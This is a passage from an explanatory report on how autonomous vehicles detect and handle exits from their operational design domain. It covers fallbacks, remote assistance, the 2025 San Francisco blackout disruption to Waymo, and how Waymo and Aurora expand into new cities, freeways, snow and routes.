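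The software can predict an exit by extrapolating from recent conditions. If visibility has fallen from 900 to 600 metres in three minutes and keeps falling at that rate, it will reach a limit of 240 metres in another 3.6 minutes. A car that is two minutes from a good place to park then has about a minute and a half to spare. Fog rarely thickens this steadily, so the software needs to update the estimate frequently. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes a recent shift in research towards using the ODD this way, with the vehicle attempting less as it approaches a limit instead of driving normally until it crosses it.

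A monitor that is too cautious also causes problems. If each car's monitor raises one false alarm per 100 hours of driving, a fleet of 1,000 cars on the road will respond needlessly ten times an hour, and some of those responses may be stops in traffic.

### Foreseeable, sudden and unrecognised exits

A company can prevent many exits from the domain before a trip begins. The edge of a geofence is on the map, so the route planner can reject any trip that crosses it. The arrival of snow is less certain. If snow is forecast for 9:00 p.m. but could arrive an hour early, and the cars need half an hour to return to their depot, the company can recall them at 7:30.

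When a car leaves its domain suddenly, it has only seconds to respond. It may come over a hill into dense fog, or meet water from a burst main. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the SAE standard does not necessarily count a brief period outside the domain as an "ODD exit" if the surroundings changed this rapidly.

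The most dangerous exit from the domain is one that the software doesn't detect. If it classifies a flooded dip as an ordinary wet road, every attribute appears to be within its limits, so the car doesn't slow down, ask for help or begin a fallback.

### A timing example

Suppose a car from the small-town service is travelling at 70 km/h on a wet road. The air is clear, but fog fills a dip ahead, and in the fog the car can detect a stationary vehicle only from 30 metres away. The braking formula from the cut-in example gives the car's stopping distance, using its own speed as the closing speed and the same half-second delay and wet-road deceleration of 4 m/s².

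At 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, the stopping distance is 9.7 + 47.3 = 57 metres, almost twice the distance the car can see in the fog. Czarnecki, in *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, gives the general principle that the distance at which a car can perceive an obstacle limits its safe speed. Here the limit is 49 km/h, the speed at which the stopping distance is 30 metres.

| Where the software recognises the fog | What the car can do |
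|---|---|
| 57 m before the fog | Stop before entering |
| 34 m before the fog | Enter at 49 km/h, slowly enough to stop within the distance it can see |
| At the edge | Slow to 49 km/h only after 34 m in the fog |
| 20 m inside, about a second later | Slow to 49 km/h only after 54 m in the fog |

If a van has broken down 30 metres inside the fog, a car that begins to respond at the edge will hit it at about 53 km/h. Another 34 metres of warning would prevent the crash. Even if the car's own sensors couldn't give that warning, a report from a car that had already passed through the dip could.

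At 49 km/h the car can avoid the van, but it is still outside its ODD, which requires 200 metres of visibility. It now needs somewhere to stop, and the middle of the fog is a bad place because the driver behind can't see far either.

### Monitoring whether inputs are familiar

The loop described so far checks conditions that an engineer could write down, such as visibility and road type. Another kind of monitor checks whether camera images or other sensor data resemble the software's training data. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the two and calls the second kind out-of-distribution monitoring, because it looks for data unlike the training data.

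One such monitor uses a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The network is trained on a set of images, so a large reconstruction error suggests that a new image is unlike them. Other monitors measure how far an input lies from the nearest training examples, or flag predictions with low confidence scores. Most of these methods suit software that assigns one label to a whole image, and far fewer exist for software that has to find every pedestrian and vehicle in a scene.

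The two boundaries can differ in either direction, as these invented examples show.

| | Similar to the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A wet street on an ordinary evening | A cyclist carrying a mattress |
| **Outside the ODD** | Black ice that looks like a wet road | A street under deep snow |

The boundary of an ODD differs from that of the training distribution because an ODD describes the world in terms such as temperature and road type, while the distribution consists of patterns in the data. An ODD that permits cyclists permits a cyclist carrying a mattress, even if the training data included nothing similar. Black ice is outside an ODD that excludes ice, but it may produce a camera image much like thousands in the training set. Developers usually collect training data to represent the ODD, so the two should overlap a good deal, but no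 collection includes everything the ODD permits.

Neither boundary shows exactly where the software will make mistakes. The software may recognise the cyclist despite the mattress, and it may miss a pedestrian in a scene much like its training data. Dario and colleagues therefore distinguish a third kind of monitoring, which looks for signs in the model's internal activity or outputs that its prediction is wrong. For example, a detected "pedestrian" that vanishes for one frame and reappears as a "cyclist" would suggest an error in any weather.

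These monitors can catch some exits that an attribute check misses. A flooded dip might trigger an alarm because the reflections look strange, even if the ODD specification doesn't cover floods. But unfamiliarity alone doesn't show what is wrong or whether stopping would help. Dario and colleagues tested their framework on software that finds runways during aircraft landings, where scenes vary much less than on a city street.

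### When a fault shrinks the domain

A car can also leave its domain when part of the car stops working, even if the weather and road stay the same. In *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell proposes that the vehicle keep a version of its ODD in software and change it during the trip to match its current capabilities. Colwell developed the idea at the University of Waterloo and published it in 2018 with Czarnecki and others. They call the reduced version the restricted operational domain.

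A health monitor checks the vehicle's functions. When one degrades, the software works out which part of the ODD the vehicle can still handle, and a second monitor checks whether the current situation is inside that part:

restricted domain = the situations in the ODD that the vehicle can handle with what still works

Suppose a fault cuts the range of a car's forward sensors to 30 metres. By the earlier calculation, the car can drive safely on a wet road at up to 49 km/h, so that speed becomes a limit of the restricted domain. A car travelling at 40 km/h on a quiet street may continue to its depot, while one travelling at 70 km/h has to slow down. If the car instead loses a sensor that it needs in the dark, its domain no longer includes night driving. It can continue for now if this happens at noon, but at midnight it is already outside its domain and must begin its fallback.

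Stopping after any important fault would be simpler, but it would strand cars that could have driven away safely. Colwell's approach, however, needs a lot of evidence. If ten components can each work or fail, the car has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and the company has to know what the car can handle in each one. The company could group many of these states together, and should probably treat most multiple faults as a reason to stop. The health monitor must also detect the fault, which is harder when a camera is slowly fogging than when it has stopped working.

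Colwell implemented the concept on the university's research vehicle, which showed that it could work but not how often it would prevent a dangerous stop or allow a dangerous trip. Czarnecki also describes a separate, much simpler backup channel that can take over and perform a minimal fallback if the main driving software has a fault. In the Waterloo vehicle, this channel used no machine learning, so an error in a learned model would not affect both the channel and the main software.

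### Handing over, slowing and stopping

At level 3, the ADS prompts the person in the driver's seat to take over. UN Regulation 157 allows at least 10 seconds to respond. If the person does not respond in that time, the car begins to stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². After a severe failure, it may begin stopping at once.

In 10 seconds, a car travelling at 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation covers, goes 361 metres. It needs another 163 metres to stop, for a total of 524 metres. When the ADS can use its map to foresee an exit from its domain, such as the end of a motorway, the regulation requires it to request a takeover early enough for the car to stop before the exit, even if nobody responds. If the exit is sudden, the ADS makes the request when it detects the problem and has to keep driving while it waits for a response. A level 3 system in a fog bank may therefore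 spend those 10 seconds driving outside its domain.

A level 4 vehicle can't rely on anyone in the car, but it doesn't have to stop at every boundary. The robotaxi that was driving at 55 km/h when a shower began could return to its domain by slowing to 40 km/h. If standing water blocks a road, the car can turn off before the water and take another route. If it can do neither, it brings itself to a minimal risk condition. California's rules accept all of these as possible responses, including driving on until the car reaches a safe place for a controlled stop. After a failure of the ADS, a car should also move a safe distance from the active lanes "to the extent practicable".

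### When stopping is itself a hazard

Sometimes a car can only stop where it is. Brettin and colleagues warn that a minimal risk condition is not necessarily safe, because the remaining risk may still be unacceptable. In their view, a car that brakes in a straight line without examining its surroundings might reach a minimal risk condition, but it has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, because it did not look for a less dangerous option.

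Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following driver reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe.

How hard a vehicle brakes affects whether the driver behind can avoid hitting it. Suppose two cars are travelling at 50 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake at 6 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid a crash. If it brakes at only 3 m/s², about 7 metres is enough. A driver following one second behind, or about 14 metres, would therefore crash only if the car in front braked at the higher rate. However, gentle braking helps only if the road ahead is clear, and a car that has just lost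 its connection or a sensor may be unable to confirm that.

The danger continues after the car stops. On a fast road, another vehicle may run into it. On a city street, a collision is less likely to be severe, but the stopped car can block a bus or a fire engine. A fallback that suits one car at a quiet junction can cause serious disruption when a hundred cars use it at once.

### Remote assistance and remote driving

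A person elsewhere can often get a stopped car moving again, either through remote assistance or by driving the car over a wireless link.

Hans and Walter (2025) argue in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* that a company should choose between remote assistance and remote driving according to its ODD and the situations in which its ADS will need help. They suggest that in practice companies tend to choose whichever is easier to integrate, usually remote assistance. Waymo and Zoox both use remote assistance. The paper works through the layers of an ODD for a level 4 truck that travels mainly on highways between freight depots.

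Remote assistance is generally sufficient at a toll or weigh station, because the procedure is predictable and the truck is already stopped. Someone has to interpret what the staff want but does not have to drive. Remote driving is better suited to roadworks, where cones may replace the lane markings and a worker with a sign may overrule the traffic lights. A remote driver can take control while the truck is still moving, whereas a remote assistant can help only after it has stopped, which may disrupt traffic. Remote driving is also better where lane markings are missing for several miles, because an assistant would have to keep helping the ADS over one short stretch after another.

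Remote assistance copes better with poor mobile coverage than remote driving does. A remote driver needs continuous video with little delay, so gaps in the network can break the usable area into what Hans and Walter call "ODD islands". Advice from a remote assistant needs less bandwidth and can arrive a few seconds late. The comparison rests on reasoning, without measurements, and Hans works for Vay, a remote-driving company. Still, the distinction between a brief question and a long stretch of difficult road is useful whichever system a company prefers.

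Brettin and colleagues identify a problem with using remote driving to take a car beyond its ODD. Suppose an ADS can't handle roadworks, so a remote driver steers the car through them, and the connection fails halfway. The car then has only its ADS, which is outside its domain and can't be assumed to stop safely. The car might brake hard in front of a lorry or drive into the workers. A more reliable network makes this less likely, but no company can guarantee the connection. Brettin and colleagues therefore propose that a car should accept remote driving only where a dedicated onboard system could bring it to an adequate stop by itself.

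Remote assistance can become overloaded because many cars share a small number of assistants. Suppose ten assistants each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day they receive five a minute, and no car waits long. If requests rise to 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next request will take seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. The backlog eventually levels off because waiting cars make no new requests, but by then a large part of the fleet has stopped.

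### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant and waited for the answer before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

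The following timeline combines Waymo's (2026) account, filed with the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January, with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | Waymo detects the first signal outages; its cars have no notable problems |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
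| About 15:00 | Waymo begins returning some cars because its own depots have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above normal and response times lengthen |
| 17:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 17:32 | The city tells companies to avoid the area of a fire; a Waymo car then blocks a street that a fire unit needs |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo about that car |
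| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives most of its reports of robotaxi problems |

At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which, by the commission's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or first responders had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion and other causes, so it doesn't measure the effect of dark signals alone.

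The city's figures are less complete because its staff had more urgent work than recording robotaxi problems. SFMTA identified 42 incidents, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The city recorded at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars, while Waymo knew of two.

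Whether the cars were outside their ODD depends on whether one considers a single car or the whole fleet. Waymo had designed its cars to handle dark signals, and each car could usually cross them. The fleet, however, depended on remote assistants, who were in short supply when hundreds of cars needed the same kind of help. An ODD normally describes the conditions around one vehicle and does not include the length of the queue for remote assistance. The safety researcher Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

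The exit was also gradual. The surge in requests came five hours after the first dark signals, and Waymo suspended service almost an hour later. The surge began within minutes of sunset, which may have contributed, although Waymo doesn't mention it. A monitor that counted dark signals across the fleet could have warned the company in the early afternoon.

Suspending service also took time to have an effect, because a car without a passenger still has to park or drive home, in this case through the same dark junctions. Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back in waves, but the city received most of its reports after the suspension. A company that relies on suspension as a fallback therefore has to start it while its cars can still get off the road.

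#### What Waymo changed

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Its staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces requests.

Bayes' rule shows why one piece of regional information can matter so much. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 10,000 is dark, and that a car fails to see the light of one working signal in 10,000. When the car sees no light, the chance that the signal is really dark is only about 50%, so it is sensible for the car to ask someone. In a marked region where half the signals are dark, the same camera image implies a 99.99% chance, and the car can proceed as at a four-way stop without asking.

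The change also removes a human check, so the region must be marked accurately. If power returns to some streets while the region is still marked as without power, a car that fails to detect a red light will be more likely to treat the junction as a four-way stop, just as cross traffic starts relying on its green light.

At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, the company said it had increased training for its hotline staff and begun sorting operational problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without the last two figures, nobody outside Waymo can estimate how large an emergency its remote staff could now handle. A blackout mark helps only with dark signals, whereas an earthquake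 could produce thousands of different questions at once about rubble, closed roads and people directing traffic by hand.

### Emergency geofencing

Since 1 July 2026, California's emergency officials have been able to impose a temporary boundary on a fleet. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines an emergency geofencing message as one that directs autonomous vehicles to leave or avoid an area because of an emergency. An official can identify the area by an address, an intersection or coordinates. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet accordingly. The restriction lasts as long as the official specifies.

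The message gives a car information that its own sensors might never detect. A street two blocks from a fire can look normal, with good visibility and little traffic, until fire crews need it. The message reduces the scope of operation but leaves the ODD unchanged.

The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, and the regulation sets no deadline for the last car to leave. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), is worded more strictly, stating that cars inside the area must exit, no others may enter, and violations can lead to permit restrictions or suspension. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department revised its definition of the area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the underlying statute.

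Other requirements that took effect on the same date deal with cars that have stopped. A company must answer its emergency line within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. It must also have people who can immobilise the car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it. These rules cover level 4 and 5 vehicles weighing less than 10,001 pounds, including robotaxis but not heavy trucks.

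If they had applied during the outage, Waymo would have had until 17:34 to direct its cars away from the fire reported at 17:32, and a dispatcher would not have been on hold at 17:53. A car that was waiting for a remote assistant or stuck behind another stopped car might still have blocked the street. The tool is also better suited to one fire than to a blackout. An order to leave a third of San Francisco would have sent hundreds of cars towards the edges of that area at once, through the dark junctions that were causing the delays.

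## How a company adds new conditions to a domain

A car that stops at the edge of its domain can strand passengers and block traffic, so companies want to expand the domain. They can add a place, such as a city with familiar roads and weather, or a condition, such as freeway speeds or snow. Waymo had to add both in Denver, where it began testing in September 2025 and accepted its first public riders on 1 September 2026.

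### From the first visit to public service

According to Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), the company first measures its cars' performance in each new city against "a proven baseline" and looks for local characteristics that need work. If the ODD already includes every condition in the city, engineers mainly have to confirm that the software drives as well there as elsewhere. If a condition is missing from the ODD, they have to make the cars able to handle it or launch a service that excludes it.

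The cars then need a map. Waymo sends a small fleet, which specialists drive by hand at first (Waymo, 2023). In Denver, about a dozen cars spent the winter recording lane markings, stop signs and crosswalks, according to Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* Streets that change after the survey presumably need to be mapped again.

Next, the cars drive themselves with a specialist in the driver's seat who can take over and reports anything unusual. Engineers also run the software in a virtual copy of the city to measure how well it handles streets that are new to it.

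These supervised miles can show what would happen with nobody at the wheel. Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, describe how engineers simulate the moments after each takeover as if the specialist had not intervened. Suppose specialists take over 400 times in 500,000 miles. In simulation, 396 of these events end harmlessly and four end in a collision. One more collision happens on the road while the software is driving. The predicted rate is then

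(4 + 1) ÷ 0.5 million miles = 10 collisions per million miles

Five is a small count, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 23. An estimate this imprecise can reveal a serious problem, but it can't show that the car drives as well as it does in a city where Waymo has operated longer. Waymo therefore combines the estimate with scenario tests, data from earlier releases and old recordings that it replays with the new software.

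If three of the four simulated collisions happen at the same kind of junction, engineers change the software. They then repeat the tests, including those for other cities, because a change that helps in Denver could make the cars drive worse in Phoenix.

Waymo removes the specialist only after a formal readiness decision, and the first passengers afterwards are its own employees. *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities* (Wessling, 2025) reported that this stage began in Miami on 18 November 2025. Employees make real trips, so they can find faults that a planned test route would miss, such as a pickup point on the wrong side of a busy road. Waymo then opens the service to selected members of the public, and later to everyone.

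| Date | Stage in Denver |
|---|---|
| September 2025 | Cars arrive; specialists begin collecting street data |
| Winter 2025–26 | About a dozen cars map the city with a specialist in the driver's seat |
| July 2026 | Driverless rides for employees |
| 1 September 2026 | Selected public riders, in a service area of 60 square miles |

Waymo has not published the results that allow it to move from employees to selected riders, or from selected riders to everyone. Some of the delay between these stages may be due more to the supply of cars than to safety. Prentzel reported that "tens of thousands" of people in Denver had downloaded the app, and the company had dozens of cars to serve them.

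### The readiness decision

In three papers, Waymo has described how it makes the readiness decision. Webb, Smith and colleagues explain that the company needs a new decision whenever it upgrades the software, makes a major hardware change, removes the specialist or significantly expands the ODD. Each decision applies to a particular ODD, use and vehicle platform. If the evidence doesn't establish readiness, Waymo delays the step and works on the problems.

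*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) says that a decision must also specify the intended size of the fleet. It treats the decision as a prediction that the company has to check. Reviewers use evidence from development to predict how the cars will perform without a driver, and the company monitors the cars after launch to see whether the prediction was right.

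*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account and lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses in a review.

| Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attack could succeed and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the test for each requirement, and the risk where it does not |
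| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a model driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff must retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Success rates for traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
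| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones appear |
| Conservative severity | Software bugs, judged by their worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour, with a deadline for fixing each serious one |
| Field safety | Monitoring after launch, and the ability to suspend service |

A new condition can affect many parts of driving at once. Snow lengthens braking distances, hides the road markings that traffic rules refer to, forces pedestrians to walk in the road and leaves more cars stuck.

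#### Who decides

A technical expert owns each method, recommends its targets and writes a report on the release under review. A steering committee of senior leaders considers the reports together and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which includes executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, then decides. The board also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

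The Board makes a qualitative judgement from the twelve results rather than adding them into one score, because Favarò and colleagues argue that no one can yet calculate a total risk from such different sources. No criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event can block a release and has done so. The 2023 paper is stricter in tone, since it commits Waymo to delaying approval when the system misses its targets. The two papers do not make clear whether a narrow miss on one criterion would always stop a launch.

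When the Board approves a release, it can still leave out a new condition, such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, and allow fewer miles in a city where it is less certain of the risk. For example, two cities can have the same rainfall limit, but cars in the city with far more heavy storms will spend more time near that limit.

The Board also decides how quickly a release spreads through the fleet. A gradual rollout limits the harm from common faults but is likely to miss rare ones. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles a week, and new software has a fault that appears once every 10,000 miles. If 5% of the cars receive the software first, engineers should see the fault about five times in the first week, compared with 100 times if every car had it. A fault that appears once every 500,000 miles has only about a 10% chance of appearing in that week.

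#### Whether outsiders can rely on it

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. They want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure, then on minimum benchmarks. Until then, an outsider can learn that Waymo compares its predicted collisions with those of human drivers, but not how large an advantage it requires or how close the Denver results came to falling short.

The company that wants to launch also assesses safety itself. A separate team of its certified safety experts writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This should catch honest mistakes, but it offers less protection if executives under pressure to expand interpret uncertain evidence in favor of launching. They are most likely to do so when evidence is thin, as it is for a new condition.

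### New cities

Waymo began carrying passengers in Phoenix in 2017. In early 2020, it was still providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there, and 5% to 10% of them were driverless. In Denver, Waymo went from its first test cars to driverless rides for the public in a year. Waymo (2025) attributes its faster expansion to experience in earlier cities.

That is probably the main reason, but money, staff, local law and the supply of vehicles also affect the pace. Waymo originally planned to open in Denver early in 2026 and missed that date by more than half a year. The same stage can also take longer in some cities than in others. Waymo announced employee rides in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver on the same day in July, Quartz reported, but Las Vegas was not among the three cities it opened on 1 September.

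The process continues after the first public ride. Waymo opened its Dallas service in February 2026 and paused it three months later over severe weather and freeway access, according to KERA News' *Waymo pauses robotaxi service in Dallas amid weather, safety concerns* (2026). By August, Waymo had opened the service to everyone.

### Freeways

Waymo took longer to add freeways than to add any recent city. Its employees began taking driverless freeway trips in Phoenix in early 2024, and the company opened freeways to riders in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in November 2025.

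Most freeway miles are easy because there are no crossing pedestrians and few junctions, but a car has to see much farther ahead than on slower roads. Webb, Smith and colleagues contrast highways with 25 mph residential roads to show how an ODD determines hardware requirements. The stopping formula from the cut-in example, with the same half-second delay and braking rates, gives the difference in distance.

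| Speed | Stopping distance, dry | Stopping distance, wet |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 15 m | 21 m |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | 75 m | 120 m |

A sensor that reliably detects a dropped ladder at 60 metres is more than adequate on the residential street but inadequate on the freeway, even in dry weather. At freeway speed, the car also has almost seven times as much kinetic energy to lose in a crash.

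Stopping after a fault is also more dangerous on a freeway. On a city street, a car can often stop at the kerb, but on a freeway it may have to cross several lanes to reach a shoulder, if there is one. Waymo's criterion for impeded progress treats stops near high-speed routes as a separate category. The company also reviews whether its staff are ready to support freeway trips, since somebody has to retrieve a car that has stopped beside fast traffic.

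Most freeway miles are uneventful, so a company can test for many miles and encounter few of the situations that matter. Suppose test cars pass through 1,000 freeway work zones without a mistake. By the rule of three, the chance of a mistake could still be as high as 0.3% per work zone. If the public service then drives through 5,000 work zones a week, its cars could make 15 mistakes a week. Waymo paused its highway service in May 2026, six months after opening it to riders, to improve how its cars drive through construction zones (Semafor, *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding*, 2026).

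### Snow

In its October 2025 account of its winter work, Waymo starts by dividing snow into separate conditions: light dustings, whiteouts, slush, tyre tracks, ploughed roads and ice. A car that can handle falling snow on a wet road may not handle the same street the next morning, after the slush has frozen.

The main physical difference is grip. With rough values for how hard a car can brake on each surface, the stopping formula gives these distances from 50 km/h:

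| Surface | Braking rate | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Dry road | 7 m/s² | 21 m |
| Wet road | 4 m/s² | 31 m |
| Packed snow | 2 m/s² | 55 m |
| Ice | 1 m/s² | 103 m |

The car would have to slow to about 21 km/h to stop within 21 metres on the ice. Waymo's software distinguishes snow, slush and ice from normal road, and reduces speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Slowing down may not be enough on a hill. A downhill slope of 10% pulls the car forward at about 1 m/s², which cancels all the braking the ice allows, so the car can't stop at any speed and has to avoid the street.

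The car also has to detect the ice. Frances Zhu, who studies autonomous systems at the Colorado School of Mines, told Westword that black ice is "nearly invisible even to advanced sensors". Waymo's cars can detect a loss of grip and send its location to the rest of the fleet, according to *Is Waymo ready for winter?* This warns later cars, but not the first one to reach the ice.

Snow can also cover lane markings, signs and sensors. Waymo has added heaters and small wipers to keep the sensors clear. Morteza Lahijanian, a robotics researcher at the University of Colorado Boulder, asked in The Denver Gazette (2025) how the cars would read snow-covered signs and whether hail might damage the roof sensors, and concluded that Waymo needed to do more testing.

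#### The evidence before the Denver launch

By October 2025, Waymo had driven "tens of thousands of miles" in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. That is enough to train software and find common faults, but not to establish a crash rate. Even 90,000 miles without a crash would leave an upper bound of 33 crashes per million miles, almost nine times the human benchmark for injury crashes in Waymo's existing cities. Any specialists on board would also have prevented some crashes, so Waymo has to rely heavily on simulation and closed-course tests to justify driverless operation in snow.

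Waymo (2025) was still validating its sixth-generation system for snow and ice when it began driving in Minneapolis in November 2025. Denver was supposed to provide more experience, but the city had its warmest and driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo responded that every car benefits from what the others learn, including those in Minneapolis snowstorms. That is reasonable for general skills such as recognising slush or controlling a skid, but less convincing for local details such as the order in which Denver ploughs its streets or where its meltwater freezes overnight.

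#### What Waymo does when snow settles

Denver averages about 56 inches of snow a year, while Nashville, previously the coldest city in Waymo's service, averages less than five, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. When Waymo launched driverless rides in Denver, it did not say whether its cars would drive in snow. The company has said only that it designs them to stop safely when conditions deteriorate.

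Waymo has an internal policy, since it promises "clear guidelines" about when its cars operate in local conditions. But it has not published the snow depth or level of grip at which it would stop service, or a list of streets where it would do so. *Is Waymo ready for winter?* reports that the company may pause when roads are unsafe and most people are staying at home. That would cover a blizzard, but it doesn't make clear whether the cars would run the next day, when people have gone back to work on ploughed main roads while the side streets are still icy.

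Waymo's California permit excludes snow and ice for the Ojai, the model it uses in Denver, but that exclusion does not apply in Colorado. The Denver launch shows that Waymo considers its cars ready for the city, with some way of handling winter, but it does not establish that they carry passengers on snow-covered streets. Opening in September probably also gave the company a few weeks of public service before it had to decide whether to carry passengers in snow.

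### What carries over between cities

Waymo calls its system "generalizable" and reports that it finds fewer local peculiarities in each new city. Much of what the system learns in one city applies in others, because the cars have the same sensors and brakes everywhere and a cyclist in Tampa looks much like one in Phoenix. Experience with weather can also transfer. Waymo credits rain testing in Miami with enabling driverless service on wet days in California and Phoenix.

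Maps, traffic laws and depots don't carry over from one city to another, and neither does the training that Waymo gives local firefighters and police. Drainage also differs, though this is less obvious. A car may handle 20 mm/h of rain well in a city where the water runs off, but encounter a flooded underpass in the same rain elsewhere.

When a company uses the same software in every city, the software's weaknesses carry over too. A fault in recognising flooded roads, for example, does no harm until the cars reach a place where streets flood. In May 2026, Waymo suspended service in six cities after its cars drove onto flooded roads.

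The best public evidence that the software transfers to new areas is the crash record after launch. In all five areas in Waymo's comparison, its cars had at least 65% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, despite large differences in roads and traffic. If the software had adapted only to Phoenix, it should have done much worse elsewhere. But none of the five areas has a snowy winter, and the newest cities are not in the comparison. Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) cited 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries, but that figure came from other places.

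CleanTechnica (2025) reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice. The audit supports the claim that Waymo trains its remote assistants properly, which matters in every city, but it did not assess whether the cars were ready for a new one.

Waymo could provide a much stronger test of how well its evidence transfers to a new city if it published its predicted crash rate before opening there and the actual rate a year later. Outsiders could then also see the cases in which it was wrong. Waymo already predicts how each release will perform and compares the prediction with what happens.

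### New vehicles in an unchanged domain

A company that changes its vehicle may need new evidence even if every road and weather condition in its ODD stays the same, because its earlier tests used the old vehicle. A different body moves the sensors and creates different blind spots. Different brakes, tyres or weight change how quickly the car stops, and new backup systems may respond differently to a fault.

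Small changes can matter near a limit. In the dry-road cut-in described earlier, a car closing on a van at 40 km/h needs a gap of 14.4 metres if it can brake at 7 m/s², but 15.8 metres if it can brake at only 6 m/s². In a test with a 15-metre gap, a new vehicle with the weaker braking would therefore crash where the old one passed, even with the same software on the same road.

Favarò and colleagues allow reviewers to use data from earlier vehicle configurations where they remain relevant to the new one's behaviour. Millions of miles in a Jaguar provide good evidence about how other drivers behave at a junction, some evidence about the software's decisions, and very little about whether a new camera housing collects ice. Waymo can add special reviews when it changes the sensors or the base vehicle.

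The Ojai therefore needed the California DMV's approval for the driverless ODDs in which Waymo was already operating, according to a footnote in Waymo's filing with the state's utilities commission. Waymo is starting its next model, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, with a specialist on board. Testing a new vehicle in a familiar city also makes faults easier to trace. If an Ojai hesitates at junctions in Denver, the cause could be the vehicle or the city, but if it hesitates in Phoenix, where the Jaguars do not, engineers should look at the vehicle first.

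## How expansion differs between robotaxis, trucks and private cars

Waymo began on city streets and added freeways late. Truck developers begin on freeways, and carmakers have begun with traffic jams on freeways. The order of expansion depends largely on who chooses the trips. A robotaxi company can refuse a ride that would leave its domain, and a truck developer can pick loads that fit, but a carmaker can't control where its customers drive.

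A robotaxi company usually needs to expand its service area first. If trips started and ended at random points in a city, a service covering a share p of the city could serve only p² of them, because both ends of a trip must be inside its area. Covering 30% of the city would give it 9% of the trips, and covering 60% would give it 36%. Real trips are shorter and cluster in the centre, so the first few districts allow a larger share of trips than this, but a service with a small area still loses many customers whose destinations are just outside it.

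A truck that shuttles between two terminals doesn't have this problem. One road serves every load that customers ship between them.

### Aurora's trucks

Aurora Innovation, a Pittsburgh company that develops an ADS for heavy trucks, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. In its results for that year, Aurora (2026) lists four software releases, each of which widened the domain.

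| Release | What it added |
|---|---|
| First, April 2025 | Dallas to Houston and back |
| Second, 2025 | Night driving |
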